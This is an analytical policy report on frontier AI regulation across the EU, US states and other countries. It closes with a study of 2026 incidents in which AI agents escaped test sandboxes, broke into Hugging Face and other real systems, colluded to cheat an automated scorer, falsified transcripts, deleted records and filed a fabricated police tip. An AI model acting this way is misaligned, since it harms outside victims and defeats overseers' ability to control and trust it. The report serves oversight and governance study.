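| Singapore | Organisations that choose to follow the guidance | What they volunteer | Voluntary testing | None under the guidance | Officials can revise it at any time | None |
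| India | Developers and users of AI, through voluntary guidelines | What companies volunteer | No required checks on frontier models | General laws and content rules | Guidelines that ministers can replace | None |
| China | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Security assessments and registered algorithms | Company tests and official review | Officials can delay or stop a service | Binding rules, but only voluntary frontier commitments | Strong on content; none on severe frontier risks |

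## How EU and US rules reach other countries

A company that sells the same model in many countries may find it easiest to follow the strictest rules in all of them. Governments without a frontier AI statute could then benefit from the EU AI Act, or from the disclosure laws of California and New York. But the United States also discourages other countries from regulating American companies.

### What the EU requires of frontier developers

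Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 55* (Mishcon de Reya) also requires developers of models with systemic risk to attack their own models to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure the models against theft.

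The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk, test each model against them with a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. This applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it.

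That is close to what companies promised at Seoul, and they still choose their own tiers. The main difference is that by the day of launch, the company must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted report justifying its decision, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete it within 15 business days. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to launch. The Code also sets deadlines for the first report on an incident, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death.

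The Commission announced 26 initial signatories to the code in August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21. Many were small firms far from the frontier, but the list also included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer appears on the list. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act if they sell covered models in the EU, and must show their compliance in another way.

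### What the Commission can do about a breach

The Commission could not punish a frontier developer for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain a model for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). In extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company can also be fined up to that amount for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. Halden, the invented American developer, would lose ten times the maximum fine by delaying a model, so the threat of losing European customers matters more to it than the fine.

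The Commission has so far only asked companies for information. In late August it sent its first formal requests, which companies must answer. Some went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins, including how many had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that companies had been reporting incidents but that her officials had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

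Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. Because the agents escaped during tests, the companies could argue that the Act's exemption for research applies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk. If the Commission loses that argument, the Act will apply much less to models not yet used outside the company.

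Staffing is another limit. The AI Office was adding 38 people when enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. A year earlier, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led work on the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit alone. They cited UK AISI as the model for recruiting. By May 2026, UK AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview while the Commission was still discussing access with Anthropic, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported. The Commission did not have its enforcement powers then, and it is now building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

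### One duty, from Brussels to London

Suppose Halden has signed the Code and is about to launch a model in Paris and London. In its risk assessment, Halden finds that the model gives too much help to someone trying to make a pathogen. It adds a filter, retests the model and decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. It then launches the same product in both cities, so users in London get a safeguard that no British law requires.

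The British government gets much less. Halden's full report goes to the AI Office, which has to keep it confidential. The Code asks Halden to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets it remove sensitive commercial information. British officials therefore may not know why Halden added the filter or how often it fails. If Halden later switched it off for British users, the Commission would have no reason to act unless this also created a risk in the EU.

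Halden could also launch in the UK first. It would still have to notify the Commission and show the AI Office its safety framework before launching the model in the EU, but its risk report would not be due until the EU launch. People in the UK could therefore be using the model before Halden had finished the full assessment. Samwald and colleagues also let companies withhold from the AI Office anything that their own national security laws require them to redact. The US can therefore limit what the EU learns, as well as what the UK does.

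### When the Brussels effect should occur

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set standards beyond its borders. In her account, a regulator has this power if it governs a large market, has the capacity to enforce its rules and is willing to make them strict. The rules also have to target something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, companies must find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard worldwide than to sell different versions. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new privacy law to its customers everywhere.

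The EU meets most of these conditions for frontier AI. It has about 450 million people, who will not move abroad to get AI services, and its rules are stricter than those of almost any other jurisdiction. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Enforcement is still unproven. The condition most in doubt is whether companies will offer the same version everywhere, which depends on the safeguard.

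In this illustration, Halden's filter blocks some harmless requests, which costs Halden $5 million a year in sales outside Europe. Testing and supporting a second version without the filter would cost $8 million, so Halden keeps the filter everywhere. Now suppose the European assessment takes an extra month. Delaying the launch everywhere would cost Halden $60 million in sales outside Europe, while blocking European users for that month costs almost nothing to arrange, so Halden will launch elsewhere first.

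The safeguards most likely to reach other countries are those built into the model. For example, Samwald and colleagues suggest removing dangerous material, such as information about pathogens, from the training data, and no company will train a second frontier model for Britain just to include it. They also suggest filtering a model's answers and limiting early access to vetted users, but a company can confine those measures to one region much more cheaply.

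| Product | In Britain | In the EU | Main legal reason for the EU delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI | October 2024 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Late 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition rules, according to Apple |
| OpenAI's Sora | February 2025 | February 2025 | Unclear; both markets waited over two months after the US launch |

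These delays show how easily companies can treat markets differently. British users got the first three products months before most Europeans did, so they missed whatever protection the delay gave Europeans. Britain's own laws, or its closeness to the EU, can also hold up a launch, as happened with Sora.

When a company changes a product to satisfy a European regulator, the change only sometimes reaches users elsewhere. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI restored it four weeks later with an age check for Italian users, and in the same week it let users worldwide keep their conversations out of its training data. The age check did not spread because it was easy to limit to Italy. The training opt-out may be a case of the Brussels effect, though OpenAI could have been planning it anyway.

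None of these cases involved the AI Act's frontier duties, and there is no well-known case of a developer adding a safeguard worldwide because of them. The most plausible effect so far is inside companies, where a developer that has set up a risk assessment for the EU will probably use the same staff and tests for every launch. But the leading signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had safety frameworks before the Code existed, so it is hard to tell how much the Code added.

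### What California and New York make public

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators.

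New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a tougher bill, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, though New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois is the only state that also requires an audit.

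| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What anyone can read | Training data summaries; summaries of frameworks and risk reports where needed | Frameworks and reports on new models | Frameworks and reports on new models |
| What only officials see | Full risk reports and incident reports | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports |
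| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can officials withdraw a model under this law? | Yes, from the EU market | No | No |

The American laws are much weaker than the EU's, but they may be more useful to a foreign government because more of what they require is public. An official in Canberra can read Halden's framework the day Halden publishes it for California, and see when Halden changes a threshold. Anthropic, for example, published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 in December 2025. Disclosure also easily meets Bradford's last test, because it is almost impossible to confine to one market.

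Foreigners can't enforce these laws. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53. A foreign regulator could still use a company's published promise under its own consumer law if the company sold a model by advertising a safeguard that the model lacked. Companies may redact their documents to protect trade secrets or public safety. Incident reports stay confidential, and California will publish only anonymised summaries of them, starting in 2027.

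One document can largely satisfy both sets of rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU Code and, to a lesser extent, on SB 53. Companies that cover both in one document have less to gain from a separate policy for each market, so the stricter of two overlapping duties is more likely to shape the whole document.

### Federal attempts to override state law

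In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to put a similar measure in the annual defence bill failed later that year.

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Department of Commerce to identify state AI laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. The order alone cannot cancel California's SB 53, but a court could strike down the law if, for instance, it placed too heavy a burden on trade between states. Congress could also replace it, and the FRONTIER Act would replace its disclosure rules for frontier developers.

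This dispute affects foreign governments, but they have no say in its outcome. If Congress overrode SB 53 and required less disclosure, readers in London and Tokyo would lose access to the same documents as readers in Los Angeles. A federal law with stronger disclosure duties, such as the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits, could leave them better informed than they are now.

### American pressure on other governments

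US officials have opposed foreign rules on American technology companies. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its companies. Britain gave its own reasons for not signing the summit's declaration, including that the text did not deal adequately with national security.

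A public speech shows what Washington wanted. It takes more to show that another government changed its plans as a result.

| Case | What is documented | What people infer | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| British frontier AI bill, 2025 | Press reports, citing Labour sources, of a delay to stay in step with Washington | That fear of American retaliation stopped the bill | Growth, copyright and a decision to widen the bill |
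| EU directive on AI liability, 2025 | The Commission withdrew it in the week of Vance's speech | That the speech caused the withdrawal | Member states could not agree on it |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | The US mission in Brussels objected to the draft; the Code came out two months late | That the objections delayed or weakened it | Lobbying by companies and a difficult drafting process |
| EU rules on high-risk AI, 2026 | The EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 | That trade pressure contributed | Technical standards were late, and European companies asked for more time |
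| Canada's digital services tax, 2025 | Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada dropped it two days later | Very little | Canada wanted a wider trade deal |

The Canadian case is the clearest because Ottawa retreated quickly after a specific demand and a threat, and openly linked its decision to the talks. However, that case concerned a tax, and the evidence in cases about AI safety rules is mostly timing and unnamed sources. Virkkunen denied that American pressure was behind the EU's retreat on regulation in early 2025 and said the aim was to make Europe more competitive, but she would have had reason to say this even if American pressure had played a part.

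Trade agreements provide some firmer evidence. In August 2025 the EU and the United States agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". That November, South Korea promised that its laws on digital services would not create unnecessary barriers for American companies. Neither text mentioned frontier AI safety rules, but a trade negotiator could cite either promise against a new duty that fell mainly on American developers. Britain signed a technology partnership with the United States in September 2025, and press reports three months later said that Washington had suspended it over unrelated trade disputes. The reported suspension could lead a minister to conclude that an AI bill might also provoke US retaliation, even if no US official had mentioned AI.

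American influence is hard to measure because a government that expects retaliation may quietly drop a plan without being threatened. Researchers will underestimate the pressure if they count only explicit threats, and overestimate it if they treat every delay as a concession to Washington.

Domestic politics explains at least as much of the retreat from binding AI rules as American pressure does. Canada's AI bill lapsed two weeks before Trump returned to office, Australia's own economic advisers had urged it to pause its guardrails, and no American had asked British ministers to broaden their short bill. South Korea depends heavily on the United States for its defence, but still brought its AI law into force in January 2026, though it has applied the law leniently. The EU postponed its high-risk rules but began enforcing its duties for frontier AI on schedule.

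The EU may be the next test of whether American pressure works. Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would give him two prominent examples.

### Relying on foreign law or copying it

Relying on foreign law costs a government nothing and gives companies no reason to leave the country's market. It makes most sense for a small country that could not staff a regulator. But it gives the government no power to act, and a vote in Brussels or Washington can end the protection. A foreign regulator will also set its own priorities. The European Commission asked which incidents had affected Europe, and it has little reason to assign scarce staff to a break-in at an Australian health portal.

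Copying the whole EU regime would give a government more control, but also the regime's faults. The Code's safety chapter was written on the assumption that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. Its drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold. A country that wrote the same number into its own statute would need a quick way to change it. It would also need enough specialists to understand the reports, since a ministry with only two AI specialists could make little use of them.

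A government could copy only the part of another jurisdiction's rules it lacks. The UK Parliament could require any company that sells a model in Britain and files a risk report on it with the AI Office to give UK AISI the same report on the same day. Halden would already have written the report, so complying would take little extra work, although it would worry about leaks. The AI Office's duty of confidentiality would not prevent this, because Halden is free to share its own document. UK AISI could then concentrate on checking Halden's claims. Similarly, Britain's medicines regulator can rely on approvals from trusted counterparts abroad when it assesses a drug.

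Such a law would not cover a model that Halden never launched in the EU. Britain could cover it by requiring an equivalent report for any frontier model on sale in Britain. It could borrow Californian wording for the parts that companies must publish. The largest American developers already have to publish the same information at home, so the US government would also find it harder to attack the law as a foreign barrier.

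## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 showed about each tool

In four cases that became public in 2026, AI agents did something to an outside organisation that nobody had asked them to do. None of the tools that governments rely on prevented these incidents. Some of the affected organisations learned what had happened within days, and others only after months.

### Four cases and how long they took to surface

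In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests and told Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

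OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Within two days of starting, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

In the third case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI reported the breach to the Australian government on 10 September.

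In the fourth case, Anthropic's models sent false information to American authorities. One invented a witness account and submitted it to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A spam filter caught the tip before any detective saw it. The models also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them.

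| Case | Date of event | When the company knew | When it told the victim or government | Who found it | Delay from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 9 days from the start |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | 24 July | 27 July | Anthropic | 88 to 117 days for the earliest |
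| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | OpenAI | 84 days |
| Police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Anthropic | 81 days |
| Visa applications | One in May 2026, 19 in August of a disputed year | Late September | 8 October | Anthropic | At least 130 days for the May application |

Accounts disagree on the dates of the visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the batch of 19 to August 2025, while MeriTalk, citing *The New York Times*, puts all 20 between May and August 2026. The delay for the batch of 19 was therefore either 38 to 68 days or more than 400 days.

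### Most of the delay came before discovery

According to the dates in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), the tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic then took another nine to tell the police. The earliest of Anthropic's three breaches went unnoticed for at least 85 days, but the company notified the victims three days after finding the breaches. A short reporting deadline does little about such long delays in discovery if it runs only from the day the company discovers the incident.

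OpenAI had several chances to discover its problem earlier. According to its technical report, around 26 May an internal team saw agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test that was behaving strangely, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and made some repairs. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

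OpenAI conceded that some of these early signals could have triggered a faster response. It said the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' communication.

Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. It missed a batch of transcripts (records of what a model did) that included a fourth breach, from January. The breach went unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic found the batch in August, partly because it was gathering material for an outside review by METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

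### The contractor and the testers

Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests, designed the exercises during which all four of Anthropic's breaches occurred, according to SecurityWeek. In each exercise, the model was told to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the model had access and attacked real systems.

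Anthropic accepted that both companies had missed chances to prevent this. Either could have checked the connections before the tests began or reviewed the records more thoroughly. The same kind of fault was present in January and still undetected in July, so each company may have assumed the other was checking.

The pledges and safety frameworks make developers responsible, but developers may hand some of the riskiest work to a contractor. Anthropic has since set requirements for its partners to meet before they run an unreleased model without its cybersecurity safeguards. A government could make such requirements a condition of approving outside evaluators.

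Government testers need similar controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on 4 August UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. This incident, which is separate from the four cases, weakens the assumption that more testing always means less risk. A mistake in containing a model with its safeguards off can be more dangerous than the same mistake with a released product.

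### What METR could and could not establish

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best independent evidence on any of the cases. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it, rather than to steal the answers.

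The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. An auditor who relies on a developer's logs therefore needs some way to check that they are genuine. There was also so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

OpenAI gave the investigators more data when they pointed out gaps. But it chose the dates they could examine, could remove non-public information from the report, and excluded its own response and planned fixes from the inquiry. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

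Wijk and colleagues said they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry had affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions.

METR wants future investigations to examine what in a model's training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. It acknowledges this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, but a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

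Anthropic's changing account of its own breaches shows why a second look is useful. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that Mythos 5 had behaved recklessly and dismissed strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements. It also revealed that one model had deleted a victim's records, which its July post had not mentioned.

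Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four breaches for an initial eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. This access is broader than what OpenAI gave.

### What each tool contributed

| Tool | Prevented an incident? | Detected one? | Speeded disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges | No | No | No clear effect |
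| Safety frameworks | No | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Government testing | No | None of the four cases | UK AISI reported its own separate incident |
| US executive powers | No | No | No clear effect |
| Outside evaluators | No | Helped to uncover Anthropic's January breach | METR added detail about an attack already public |
| EU and state laws | No | No | No public evidence |
| General law in Australia | No | No | No |

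Some of these incidents happened during tests of a model's hacking ability, which safety frameworks call for. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal that its models might behave this badly. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the target was real and had no solution within the permitted systems, but it has now added one.

Ordinary security measures did more to contain these incidents than any of the tools in the table. Hugging Face's own defences caught the attack on the company, and the police website's spam filter stopped the false tip. When Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, the registry automatically removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run the package, and the model had used one victim's credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure.

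Public disclosure also had a clear effect. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, and the same review later found the incidents involving government websites, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. California's confidential incident reports are weaker in this respect, because a confidential report to a regulator would not have had this effect unless the regulator had warned other developers.

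The US executive influenced the disclosures much less than its later statements might suggest. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October and the State Department on 8 October, before SI Force demanded immediate reporting on 9 October. The creation of SI Force on 4 October, or the Accord a few days earlier, may have encouraged Anthropic to come forward, but the dates alone are not enough to establish that.

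Some British peers want ministers to have an emergency power to shut down AI systems or data centres, but the government has rejected their amendments (Mondaq, 2026). Such a power would not have helped in these cases, because no minister knew about the incidents while they were happening. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised they were its own.

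### Whether reporting duties would have covered the cases

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls also counts, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody died or was injured in the four cases. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case might qualify as this kind of deception, but OpenAI could argue that they did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

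The EU Code covers more of these events. Its five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach starts when a company learns that its model was involved, though OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the AI Act's research exemption applies. SI Force's statement is the broadest of the three, requiring companies to disclose incidents involving their models "immediately". But it specifies no penalty, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported a week later that the task force had not yet built its reporting system.

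The table applies each duty to all the cases, although SI Force's statement came after them.

| Case | SB 53 | EU Code | SI Force's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Arguable; by 4 August | Probably, unless the research exemption applies; by 25 July | Yes; immediately |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Probably not | Probably, unless the research exemption applies; by 29 July | Yes; immediately |
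| Medicare portal | Probably not | Possibly; five days after OpenAI learned of it | Unclear, because the victim was foreign |
| Visa applications and police tip | No | Probably not | Yes; immediately |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI went public before either deadline. Anthropic published its report on 30 July, a day after the Code's deadline, but it could have told the European Commission privately in time. A report to officials under the Code or SB 53 does not replace a warning to the victim, who may need to change passwords or check what an agent took.

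How much a reporting deadline helps depends largely on which event starts it. Even if SB 53 had covered the police tip, the 48-hour deadline that experts have proposed for California would have shortened the 81-day delay by only seven days. In the Medicare case, a deadline would have helped only if OpenAI had known about the breach well before it contacted the Australian government.

A duty to report near misses could have made more difference. If OpenAI had been obliged to report the suspicious activity behind its alert of 27 June, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the day after the attack entered Hugging Face's main systems. A five-day deadline would have fallen on 2 July, giving officials nine days before the attack entered those systems to ask why the test was still running. They would have needed staff who understood the report and enough influence to make OpenAI act on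 it.

Developers would also need internal rules about who must escalate a warning, because a deadline for the company is of little use if an engineer who first sees signs of trouble has no duty to tell anyone. In a follow-up letter, Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic for its rules on when staff must tell senior managers, the people affected and the government.

### Did voluntary oversight fail?

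The case that it failed is that OpenAI continued its tests after seeing signs of trouble, and Anthropic began looking for its own breaches only after a competitor's had become public. Both companies then decided how much to reveal. Sky TG24's *Modello IA di Anthropic invia falsa segnalazione su omicidio irrisolto* (2026), citing *The Washington Post*, reports that Anthropic did not say how many incidents its October report covered. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

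Anthropic searched its records and published what it found without any known order to do so. At least two of its victims might otherwise never have known about the breaches. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it connected the attack to its own agents, invited outside investigators in and later published a detailed account. Both companies also paused some of their work. A badly designed reporting law could discourage such searches and leave the public knowing less.

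The favourable reading fits what the companies did after discovering most of these incidents, but it does not excuse how long they took to look for them. Any reporting duty would be more useful alongside a duty to monitor tests, keep the records and review them regularly. Regulators could encourage candour by penalising companies more heavily for failing to look for incidents or deliberately concealing them than for incidents they report promptly.

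Four cases cannot show whether binding rules would have worked better. SB 53 and the EU's duties for frontier developers already applied when most of these events took place, although the Commission could not yet enforce the EU duties, so the system was not purely voluntary. Because the damage was limited, the cases also cannot show how any tool would perform in a catastrophe.

The cases are also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because they include only incidents that somebody found and disclosed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, has the same limitation. Anthropic's first search found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but missed the January breach. A developer that never searched its records would look safer than Anthropic on any count of known incidents.
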